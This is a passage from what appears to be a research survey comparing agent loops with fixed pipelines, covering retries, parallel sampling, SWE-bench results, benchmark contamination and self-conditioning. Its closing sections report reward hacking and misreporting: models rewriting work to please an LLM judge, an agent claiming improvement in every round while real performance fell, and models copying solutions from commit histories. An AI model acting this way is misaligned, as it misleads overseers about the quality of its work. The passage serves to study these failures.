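
Comparing a loop that runs ten times with a single attempt doesn't show how much the feedback helped, because the loop also had nine more attempts. For example, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports that agents beat their first attempt in all 30 comparisons after they received evaluation results. This shows that the whole procedure works, but not how much the evaluation results contributed. *DENSE* (2026), which tests another feedback method, acknowledges that it can't attribute its whole gain to feedback without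 a control group that tries again without it.

The engineering study has the same gap, but its figures allow a rough estimate of what repetition alone could do. In three independent attempts per task, o3 passed 34% on average. Of the tasks it passed at least once, it passed 61% all three times. Together, these figures mean that at least one of the three attempts passed on roughly 40% to 46% of tasks. Using the simulator only to pick the best of three designs would therefore have produced part of the improvement. Nobody reported what ten independent attempts would achieve.

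Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran the missing control on small coding models. After a failure, a model had up to eight more attempts at a short programming task, stopping as soon as a program passed the tests. One group of runs started afresh each time and saw nothing of the failed program. The others saw it together with a bare notice that it was wrong, the actual test output, or the output plus an instruction to diagnose the failure first. These are the shares of 378 tasks solved:

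| Model size (parameters) | First attempt | Fresh attempts | Notice only | Test output | Output and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The smallest model seems to score 12.2 points higher with test output than with a single attempt, but it scores 6.1 points lower than with fresh attempts. The differences at 7 billion parameters are not statistically significant. Test output also did not do significantly better than the bare notice.

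Verma thinks this happens because the model stays too close to its failed program. When it could see that program, 33% to 68% of its retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of the fresh attempts. The penalty was smaller for models whose first attempts were better. These models are tiny and the tasks are short, so the result may not hold for current agents on larger programs. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) gives more weight to test output, citing evidence that this output matters more than the pipeline's arrangement for small coding models.

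### Parallel attempts at the same budget

Gu and colleagues found a similar problem in larger reasoning models. With the same number of solutions, independent attempts beat successive revisions on both competition math and programming, because the models explored less after seeing an earlier answer. In one chain, Qwen3-14B gave nearly the same argument and the same wrong answer, 147 instead of 735, in its seventh and eighth solutions. The method of choosing a final answer didn't explain the gap, since revision still trailed when it used the same method as independent attempts. Longer prompts didn't explain it either, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code didn't reduce accuracy.

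Better feedback largely removed this disadvantage in programming. At first, the models saw errors only from a few public tests, so the loop stopped once a program passed those, even if it was wrong. When Gu and colleagues also showed the errors from the hidden tests, revision caught up with parallel sampling for two of three models. Users rarely have a hidden test suite to show the agent, though. The comparison also matched the number of solutions rather than the amount of compute, and revision used less compute per solution because the models wrote less reasoning when revising.

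Yang and colleagues charged every method for all its model calls, including critiques and judging. These are the results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the 60 math problems:

| Method | Solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 46 | 5.1¢ |
| One answer, critique and revision | 48 | 9.6¢ |
| Three answers, majority vote | 50 | 14.4¢ |
| Three answers, model as judge | 52 | 17.6¢ |

Spending another four or five cents solved about two more problems, whichever method was used. Parallel sampling scored highest but also cost the most, so the table gives no clear reason to prefer it to revision. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, solved 57 problems with a single answer to each, at 10.3¢ per problem.

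In programming, the method of choosing among the attempts made a much larger difference. Five models each wrote three programs for 100 problems, and Yang and colleagues applied several selection rules to the same programs:

| Which program the system submits | Correct out of 500 |
|---|---|
| A single attempt, for comparison | 419 |
| The one that the model, acting as judge, picks | 376 |
| The judge's pick, or the first program if the judge returns nothing usable | 437 |
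| The one that passes the most public examples | 453 |
| The best possible choice | 457 |

When the judge alone chose among three attempts, the result was worse than making one attempt, mostly because the judge often failed to return a usable choice. Running the programs on the public examples found nearly every correct program and needed no further model calls. The results of these runs are also external feedback, but the system uses them to choose between finished attempts instead of revising them, so the workflow needs no back edge.

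For longer tasks, McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |

The right-hand column counts a task as solved if any of the ten runs succeeded, so it assumes a perfect way to pick the successful run. Each short run is also an agent loop, so the comparison is between one long loop and ten short ones. Splitting the budget helped most on the two benchmarks where models only answer questions. On the other three, ten short runs beat one long run only near the maximum budget, which for SWE-Bench Pro meant more than 23 million tokens. Starting more runs makes sense only once each run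 has enough tokens to make progress. The newer models also gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath.

### Building on the best attempt so far

Evolutionary search combines the two approaches. A model writes many programs, a scoring program ranks them, and the model then edits the best ones. Such systems have produced new mathematical results, and their developers usually credit the repeated editing.

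In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared evolution, which edits earlier programs, with independent sampling, which writes each program from scratch. An edit uses about six times as many tokens as a fresh program because the prompt includes earlier programs, so they gave both methods the same number of tokens. They also removed programs that had exploited flaws in the scoring. Evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, it won by 23% to 28%, all on the same geometry problem, where edits to a good program kept improving it. These margins may understate the value of evolution, which was still improving when the comparison ended. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) also found that independent sampling could compete with evolution systems.

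Other experiments favor keeping some form of feedback. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, used a simple loop that samples up to 512 edits of the best program so far, keeps the best result and repeats. With the same number of model responses, the loop beat independent sampling at packing circles into a square but had no clear advantage on a problem about sets of numbers. It found its best packing in only 14 rounds, which can be unrolled into an acyclic chain of 14 steps, although each step still has to wait for the previous one.

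Revision can also take less compute than generating independent answers. In *UniT* (2026), a study of image generation, revising an image through four successive versions worked about as well as picking the best of ten independent images, not counting the compute used for checking and choosing.

### When parallel attempts can replace a loop

Parallel attempts work well when each one uses few resources, a reliable selector can identify a good result, and failed attempts have no lasting side effects. Short programming problems with example tests meet all three conditions. Without a reliable selector, a correct answer can go unused. In Yang and colleagues' math tests, Qwen3-Next produced at least one correct answer for each of 38 problems but submitted a correct one for only 30.

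Lasting effects are harder to work around. An agent that manages someone's email can't send ten versions of a message and then keep the best. Yang and colleagues therefore had agents draft several plans for tasks in simulated everyday apps, choose one and carry out only that one. On average this lowered success by more than four points, but many runs failed before executing any plan, so the result is weak evidence about the value of having several. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also did worse when it reviewed its own progress after every two turns, completing 55 of 160 tasks, compared with 78 without reviews. A harness that can start each attempt in a separate copy of the environment avoids the problem, which is how benchmarks can run the same command-line task ten times.

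Parallel attempts can't replace a loop when each attempt depends on the previous result. In the earlier search through 1,024 changes, ten sequential test runs were enough, but ten runs chosen in advance would still leave about 93 candidates.

Another round also helps when a task needs several discoveries in a row. Suppose it needs three, each try at a discovery succeeds one time in ten, and a verifier can recognize each success. A loop that keeps its progress needs 30 tries on average, while an independent attempt that has to make all three discoveries without feedback succeeds one time in 1,000. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once parallel sampling has solved the easier problems, each further problem often takes exponentially more computation.

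Some coding agents revise a single attempt, while others choose among several. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of several agents and found that six of the nine in which the model directs the work only revise a single attempt. SWE-agent can run several complete loops and have a reviewer model pick the best result. Agentless, the fixed pipeline described earlier, writes several patches independently and chooses one by majority vote.

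## Why did a fixed pipeline once match agent loops at repairing software?

Defenders of pipelines most often cite Agentless, the bug-fixing pipeline mentioned earlier. In July 2024 it repaired more bugs than any open-source agent on a standard benchmark, at a much lower cost than usual. Agent loops have since scored far higher, but researchers have rarely tested both designs with the same recent model.

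The benchmark is SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. A system receives the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and must produce a patch. Hidden tests check that the patch solves the problem and breaks nothing else. Most results come from two subsets: SWE-bench Lite, with 300 issues, and SWE-bench Verified, with 500 issues that software engineers reviewed.

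### How Agentless works

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, divide localization, the first of the pipeline's three stages, into three steps. The model first reads the issue and a tree of the project's file names, and lists the most suspicious files. It then reads an outline of those files, containing only the headers of classes and functions, and picks the ones to examine. Finally, it reads the full code of these and chooses the places to edit. Each step makes the text shorter but loses some of the right answers:

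| After choosing | True edit locations still included | Lines of code left |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 77.7% | 3,305 |
| Classes and functions | 55.3% | 813 |
| Edit locations | 50.8% | 246 |

In the repair stage, the model writes several patches for the locations chosen earlier. In validation, ordinary software discards patches that fail the project's existing tests and takes a majority vote among the rest. The pipeline never returns to an earlier stage, so if localization picks the wrong function, the model writes every patch for the wrong function.

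### What it scored and what it cost

On SWE-bench Lite, Agentless resolved 82 of the 300 issues. These are the results of the systems with known costs:

| System | Model | Issues resolved | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 27.33% | $0.34 |
| CodeR | GPT-4 | 28.33% | $3.34 |
| AutoCodeRover | GPT-4 | 19.00% | $0.45 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 | 18.00% | $2.51 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3 | 11.67% | $3.42 |

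SWE-agent, the best-known agent loop at the time, used about 245,000 tokens per issue, while Agentless used about 42,000. This gap accounts for most of the difference in cost.

The systems in the table ran on different models, and GPT-4o was newer than GPT-4. However, OpenDevin, another open-source agent, resolved only 17.33% with GPT-4o. Some closed-source agents did better than Agentless. AutoCodeRover-v2 reached 30.67% with GPT-4o, and the best commercial system reached 33%, so it is fairer to say that Agentless matched the agents than that it beat them.

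Most of the pipeline's success came from localization. When it generated one patch per issue, without voting or tests, it resolved 23.33% of issues, at $0.11 each. Voting among several patches raised this to 26.00%, and adding tests resolved only four more issues. A simpler pipeline that retrieved files and had GPT-4 write a patch resolved 2.67%.

Agentless wrote at least one correct patch for 41% of the issues, but failed to select a correct one for a third of those. A later version found additional files by comparing the meaning of the issue with the code, and chose among patches using tests that the model wrote to reproduce the reported bug. It resolved 32% of issues at $0.70 each.

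### Why the pipeline fitted the task

The issues in SWE-bench Lite follow a very regular pattern. In every one, the developers' fix changed a single file, and about half of the issue descriptions name that file. Xia and colleagues also found that 4.3% of the descriptions contain the exact patch and another 10% spell out the steps to a correct solution. With tasks like these, a programmer can decide in advance that the work will consist of finding the code to change, editing it and running the tests.

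When an issue gave no clue about where the bug was, closed-source agents did better than Agentless. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the agents' code-search tools. Similarly, in the household tasks discussed earlier, the freedom to go back seemed to help most when the agent had to search.

The second reason is that the models of 2024 were poor at directing long runs. Xia and colleagues argue that an agent could take 30 or 40 turns, with a wide choice of actions at each, and often failed to filter out misleading results, so one wrong step could affect everything that followed. They didn't test this argument directly, but SWE-agent's results are consistent with it. Its patches with GPT-4 were in the correct file for 61.0% of issues, compared with 68.7% for Agentless with GPT-4o.

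### Descendants of Agentless

Several later systems kept the fixed order of stages. SWE-Fixer, for example, retrieves the relevant code and then edits it.

*SGAGENT* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent inside each stage and adds a stage between finding the fault and fixing it. The new stage's agent starts from the suspected location, reads related code and suggests a repair. In one example, a system without suggestions changed a condition near the fault but missed that a call to another function also needed three more parameters. With suggestions, it fixed both. A forward-only design can therefore recover from some localization mistakes if a later stage re-examines the location.

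With Claude 3.5, SGAgent resolved 51.3% of SWE-bench Lite at $1.48 per issue, more than four times the cost of the original Agentless, which used a different model. With Claude 4, SGAgent resolved 60.7%.

### How the loops caught up

In 2025, the SWE-agent team released mini-SWE-agent, a loop with almost no added structure. It is roughly 100 lines of Python and gives the model one tool, the bash command line. The website of the SWE-bench benchmark uses it to compare models and describes it as "just a simple ReAct agent loop".

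Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent harnesses from June 2026, collected results on SWE-bench Verified. These are the percentages of issues resolved, with a dash where the survey lists no result:

| Model | Agentless | SWE-agent | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.8 | 23.2 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8 | 33.6 (early), 49.0 (with added tools) | 53.0 | – |
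| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 63.2 | – | 52.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 72.4 | 70.4 | 64.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | – | 77.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | – | – | – | 78.8 |

With GPT-4o, the pipeline led SWE-agent by 15.6 points. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was within about two points of both OpenHands (formerly OpenDevin), an agent loop with a richer set of tools, and SWE-agent with added tools.

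No model in the table has a score for both Agentless and mini-SWE-agent, so the rise from 38.8% to 78.8% doesn't show that the loop beats the pipeline. Mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only two points more than Agentless with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the pipeline might well have won if both had used the same model.

In another rough comparison, SGAgent resolved 65.4% of SWE-bench Verified, apparently with Claude 4. With Claude Sonnet 4, mini-SWE-agent scored about the same and SWE-agent scored seven points higher.

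### Where the benchmarks stand in late 2026

SWE-bench Verified can no longer separate the best systems. The testing company Vals AI stopped running it on new models because scores had reached the top of the scale. According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the leaders on September 1, 2026 were Claude Opus 5 (97.0%), DeepSeek V4 Pro (96.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (96.2%), all using mini-SWE-agent.

The pipeline's cost advantage also matters less now. DeepSeek V4 Pro used about 764,000 tokens per issue, 18 times as many as Agentless used in 2024, but cost only $0.10 per issue. GLM 5.3 Flash resolved 92.0% of issues at $0.02 each. A pipeline with the same models would probably cost less still, but only by a few cents per issue.

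Readers have good reason to distrust these high scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. Defects made 59.4% of them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the issue.

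That percentage is about 82 problems. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 unless Vals AI had corrected the tests for those problems. The audit may have been too harsh, or the model may have seen the solutions during training. Every frontier model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5.2, for instance, described one fix almost perfectly from a short hint.

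Contamination can raise a model's score in either a pipeline or a loop, because a model that memorized a fix during training can reproduce it in both. Contamination also makes comparisons between models from different years much less reliable, and most of the evidence on how loops overtook pipelines comes from such comparisons.

SWE-Bench Pro, the proposed successor, has similar problems. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026, and the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.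 A loop that can run any command has more opportunities to find such solutions than a pipeline that shows the model only selected code.

### Better tools or better models?

Better tools seem to have helped agent loops improve at first. When the model changed from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the early version of SWE-agent gained 10.4 points and Agentless gained 12.0, so a better model alone did not close the gap. The gap nearly disappeared when SWE-agent got more tools, although the entries compared may also use different releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

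Tools explain less of the later progress. SWE-agent's additional tools added 10.4 points over mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.5 points with Claude Sonnet 4. With Claude Opus 4.5, OpenHands scored less than a point higher than mini-SWE-agent. According to mini-SWE-agent's description on PyPI, the Python package index, much of the special interface its developers built in 2024 is no longer necessary.

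In Vals AI's tests, the minimal loop even beat some commercial coding agents that used the same model:

| Model and harness | Issues resolved | Cost per issue | Time per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |
| GPT-5.5, mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |

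The commercial agents were much cheaper and faster, so they may have done less work on each issue. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, also found no link between a loop's sophistication and its score. It recommends starting with a plain "while" loop and adding separate modules for controls such as turn limits and cost caps once there are several of these controls.

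The harness still matters in other ways. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly when the research group upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026. Among the 20 models with results from at least three harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Guo and colleagues found a typical gap of 13.6 points between a model's scores with its best and worst harnesses.

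Better models probably explain most of the gains since early 2025. The mini-SWE-agent score rose 12.1 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, and another 11.9 with Claude Opus 4.5. Some of these runs used different reasoning settings, and according to SWE-bench, results from versions 1 and 2 of the agent may not be comparable. But the harness remained a short loop with one tool, so it can't account for much of the 24-point rise.

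### Training models inside loops

Models may have become better at running loops because developers trained them in loops. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model works on an issue over many turns and receives a reward if its final patch passes the tests. Guo and colleagues describe a broader shift toward using training to build planning, tool use and error recovery into the model itself.

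This training is difficult because the reward arrives late. In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) explain that a run may take tens or hundreds of steps, and the final test results don't show which steps helped. They therefore train a second model to score the intermediate steps. To shorten the example runs used to train the agent, they also generate several possible actions at each step and keep the most useful one.

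Training an agent by rewarding only the final result can go badly. In a small experiment, *SWE-Ladder* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, this way on 1,149 issues. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 9.6% to 10.4%, but the average run grew from 26.5 steps to 82.9, and the share of runs that finished before reaching a resource limit fell from 84.2% to 36.0%. In another harness, the same training lowered the score from 13.0% to 11.2%.

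These figures come from one small model and a short training run, so we can't infer from them what large-scale training can do. We also can't separate the effect of loop training from other improvements in frontier models. That would require training one copy of a base model in a loop and another on separate pipeline steps, then testing each in both harnesses.

### Learning from a pipeline, then running a loop

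*SWE-Ladder* also tested a way to combine the two designs. The model always works in an ordinary loop and can take any action. During training, software labels each step as locating the fault, reproducing it or patching it, based on the tool the model used. A frozen copy of the model acts as a teacher and sees the part of the known solution that matches the step: the files and lines to change for locating, the failing tests for reproducing, and the fix itself for patching. Training covers the three skills in that order.

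| Training method | Issues resolved | Steps per issue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 26.5 |
| Reward for the final result | 10.4% | 82.9 |
| The same, with a teacher that sees the whole fix | 12.4% | 39.7 |
| The same, with one skill at a time | 16.4% | 19.3 |

Teaching all three skills at once gave 12.4%, and teaching them in reverse order gave 11.4%. The pipeline's stages were therefore useful as a curriculum, even though the finished agent did not have to follow them. Kimi-Dev similarly trained a model on the skills that Agentless uses, then adapted it to SWE-agent's loop with a small amount of additional training on examples.

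Others train models for the pipeline and keep using it. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses a version of Agentless with simpler localization and applies reinforcement learning mainly to writing the patch. Because the model writes the patch in one response and is rewarded for that response, this avoids most of the problem of late rewards.

### Where a pipeline may still win

Guo and colleagues conclude that structured pipelines can outperform freer loops when the goal is narrow and software can check the result. Their strongest evidence is Agentless's lead over SWE-agent with GPT-4o. PatchPilot, a more structured repair workflow that also refines its patches, scored highest with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (53.6%), but OpenHands resolved only three fewer issues.

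Martinez and Franch (2026), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, studied 80 systems and likewise found that no single architecture consistently performed best. The high scorers included both fixed workflows and free agents. But developers chose their own models and budgets, so the leaderboards can't show how much any design contributed to the scores.

The conclusion is plausible for current models too, but none of these sources compares a strict pipeline with a loop on the same 2026 model. SWE-bench Verified would be a poor benchmark for that comparison, since a loop already solves nearly all of its 500 tasks, and 455 of them would take a person less than an hour. Newer benchmarks may not suit the pipeline at all. In ProgramBench, which the SWE-bench team released in May 2026, models write software from scratch, so there is no existing fault for a localization stage to find.

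## Do errors reinforce themselves more in loops than in pipelines?

An agent that can go back can repair its mistakes, but they stay in its history and may make further mistakes more likely. Suppose the agent with the failing test misreads the error message and edits the wrong file. In a pipeline, every later step builds on that edit. In a loop, the agent can try again, but its history now contains a wrong diagnosis and a failed patch.

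A model's tendency to make more mistakes after seeing its own is called self-conditioning. Loops can also go wrong when a model keeps revising its work to satisfy an imperfect judge, because the judge's score may rise while the work gets no better. Researchers have found both effects, but several of their main experiments used a fixed number of steps in a fixed order, which an acyclic workflow could also run.

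### Errors that lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured self-conditioning with a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the correct total is 12 after "apple" and −18 after "chair".

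If errors were independent, a model that was right on 99% of turns would have about an even chance of completing 68 turns without a mistake. Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main test, was almost perfect on the first turn but fell below one half within 15 turns, so it averaged at most about 95.5% per turn.

The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn on whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so wrong totals carried over from earlier turns can't explain the drop.

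Models' accuracy could fall over many turns because the history gets longer or because it contains mistakes. To separate the two causes, an experiment replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a set share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the whole history was correct, the models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length explains part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose.

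Larger models coped better with length but not with errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but got steadily worse the more mistakes it contained. The proposed explanation is that models are trained to predict the likely continuation of a text, and a list of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

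This task doesn't require a cycle, because the words arrive in a fixed order, the model never chooses its next step, and the run ends after the last word. Self-conditioning occurs because each step's input includes the earlier answers, so an acyclic workflow that passes its full transcript from step to step would have the same problem.

### How much it costs an agent

In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in ALFWorld, the household simulation. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs with no failed actions, but in 6.7% of runs where failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the history. This comparison exaggerates the effect because hard tasks cause both more failed actions and more failed runs.

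They therefore paused runs a quarter of the way through or halfway, and continued each from the same state with the same number of actions left. In some copies they inserted failed actions that had changed nothing in the household. In others they inserted neutral turns of the same length. These are the changes in success, in percentage points:

| Turns inserted | Failures, at a quarter | Neutral text, at a quarter | Failures, halfway | Neutral text, halfway |
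|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −8.8 | −5.9 |

The failures lowered performance by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did. With three turns inserted, neutral text alone produced about two-thirds of the loss, so the added length accounted for more of it than the mistakes did.

Deleting one failed turn from a history raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. The larger gains overstate the effect of the mistakes themselves, because they come from a different set of runs and because deletion also shortens the history.

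It is harder to tell how often self-conditioning causes ordinary runs to fail. Sinha and colleagues searched descriptions of failed runs for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in 48% of failures on ALFWorld, 33% on WebShop and 20% on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. These percentages are rough, since an agent may also repeat a mistake because it has found no alternative.

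### A wrong number that persists

A long run can fail for several reasons, which a single success score does not distinguish. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored three of them separately. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each, it had to write how many records it had seen, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to flag the record as a duplicate instead of processing it. The model's own answers stayed in its history.

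In 20 runs, the model never got the count wrong, and its copying and addition remained fairly stable. Its error rate at recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Self-conditioning isn't needed to explain this increase. Duplicates of records 5 or 40 steps back were no harder to catch late in the run. The additional errors were missed duplicates of records 150 or more steps back, which could occur only later in the run, and false alarms, which rose from 1 to 39 as more codes accumulated.

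Serval then changed one of the model's past answers so that its count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When every later message began with the correct count, all 20 runs recovered within two steps. In the lookup task the model made new mistakes, but here it carried a false value forward, much as a pipeline spreads an early error.

Adding irrelevant text to the prompt before each record made the count go wrong in all 20 runs, as did adding a list of the codes seen so far, although the list reduced errors with duplicates. In a follow-up test with the irrelevant text, 15 of 20 runs miscounted without a reminder of the count, and none did with one. It therefore seems safer for the harness to keep such values in ordinary software and give the model the exact number at each step. These results come from one small model, and current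 models with reasoning turned on may behave differently.

### Reasoning, checking and forgetting

Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning in the lookup task. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern. The history also left out the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models didn't refer back to their old answers. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not have the same effect.

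Reasoning models are more vulnerable when the mistake is a failed attempt at the same problem. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 of them a wrong draft solution and told them to check it before writing their own. These are the results on 21 of the harder problems from a 2025 math contest:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% |
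| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% |

The strongest models largely resisted the effect of a wrong draft. Across four contests, GPT-5 never lost more than 6.3 points of accuracy and Gemini 3 Pro never lost more than 3.9. The other models generally lost much more, and telling them that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy. On the Game of 24, their new solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without it were.

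Qwen3-32B belongs to the model family that ignored its past errors in the lookup task. The difference is probably that those errors concerned other words, while a draft of the same problem suggests a particular way to solve it. A coding agent revising its own failed patch is also working from a draft of the same problem. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly refined its own answers, its accuracy gradually fell, while the accuracy of majority voting among independent answers rose. This fits the earlier finding that small coding models often did better when they started over.

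Asking models to check themselves is less reliable. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total, and recompute it if necessary, before handling each new word. Gemma 3 improved at first, but the checks filled its context, and its accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

Gemma 3 stayed accurate for longer when it could see only the most recent turns, and the fewer turns it saw, the better it did. A short history suits the lookup task because the model needs only the latest total. Most agents need some older information, but a harness can still remove or summarize failed attempts and keep the loop.

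The harness has to be careful about what it removes, because deleting the record of a mistake doesn't undo the mistake. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, paused 319 runs in which an agent had saved a wrong value while filling in something like a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued the runs with different versions of the history. The score is the share of the next few entries that ended up correct:

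| History | Score |
|---|---|
| Original, plus a note with no information | 51% |
| Original, plus a truthful note about the error and the correct value | 66% |
| Original | 50% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had saved the correct value | 44% |

The rewritten history contained the correct value but made the work look finished when it wasn't. A fresh attempt should therefore begin with an accurate account of the current state, including any remaining errors.

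### Revising to please a judge

Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. It usually occurs during training, but a model can also do it within a conversation by revising its output in response to feedback.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 23 human-written college application essays. A model acting as judge gave each essay comments and a score from 1 to 10, and a second copy of the same model rewrote it. This loop ran five times per essay, with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4. Human annotators, three per version, then rated the essays using the judge's scoring guide, without knowing each version's history.

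With GPT-3.5, the judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. The judge then rated the rewritten essays much higher than the humans did, and in the last round the human ratings fell while the judge's stayed level. Both sets of ratings kept improving only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge also rated the essays too highly, but the gap was smaller and the human ratings rose in the later rounds. Both models are several generations old.

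Seeing the conversation seems to have affected the judge's scores. A copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time, without the earlier drafts and comments, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores also became statistically insignificant when the writer and the judge saw different numbers of past rounds. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of a model with the same context come to misread the scoring guide in the same way.

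They also describe a study from the same year by a different group, led by Alexander Pan, in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement. According to simulated readers, toxicity rose along with engagement. Even if the judge measured engagement correctly, the harm would still come from what it left out.

Later studies found similar problems in other settings, although none of those discussed here repeats the essay experiment. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes a pilot in which an agent repeatedly modified a system whose real performance depended on simulated users that the agent couldn't access. The agent reported an improvement in all 54 rounds, but performance stayed the same or fell in 56% of them. When the agent's own verdict decided which changes to keep, later changes lowered performance by 19% from its peak.

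A separate judge that read the full work and every change did not solve this. Of the changes it accepted, 44% made performance worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. The same judge accepted no harmful changes on another task, where the work itself contained everything needed to check it. The loop also worked well when the simulated users determined which changes to keep. Average performance reached 110 when the agent learned only whether each change had passed, and 113 when it also saw the measurements. This suggests that the main benefit came from rejecting bad changes, not from telling the agent more about them.

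*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that rewrote another model's instructions to raise the scores a judge gave its output. The judge favored certain keywords, so the loop added an instruction to begin every explanation with a standard paragraph full of them. The scores rose, although the paragraph added nothing to the explanations.

Training against a judge can produce a much larger gap. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on grade-school math using a judge that could not see the correct answers. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Training changes the model itself, so forbidding cycles in a workflow that later uses it would not help.

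### More attempts at the same judge

Parallel attempts avoid some of this pressure, because a model that never sees the judge's comments can't adapt to them. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are right, and that a judge accepts every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 81%

With independent attempts, this share stays the same. Now suppose that the model revises its answers in response to the judge's comments until half of its wrong answers are convincing enough to pass. If it gets no better at the task, the share falls to

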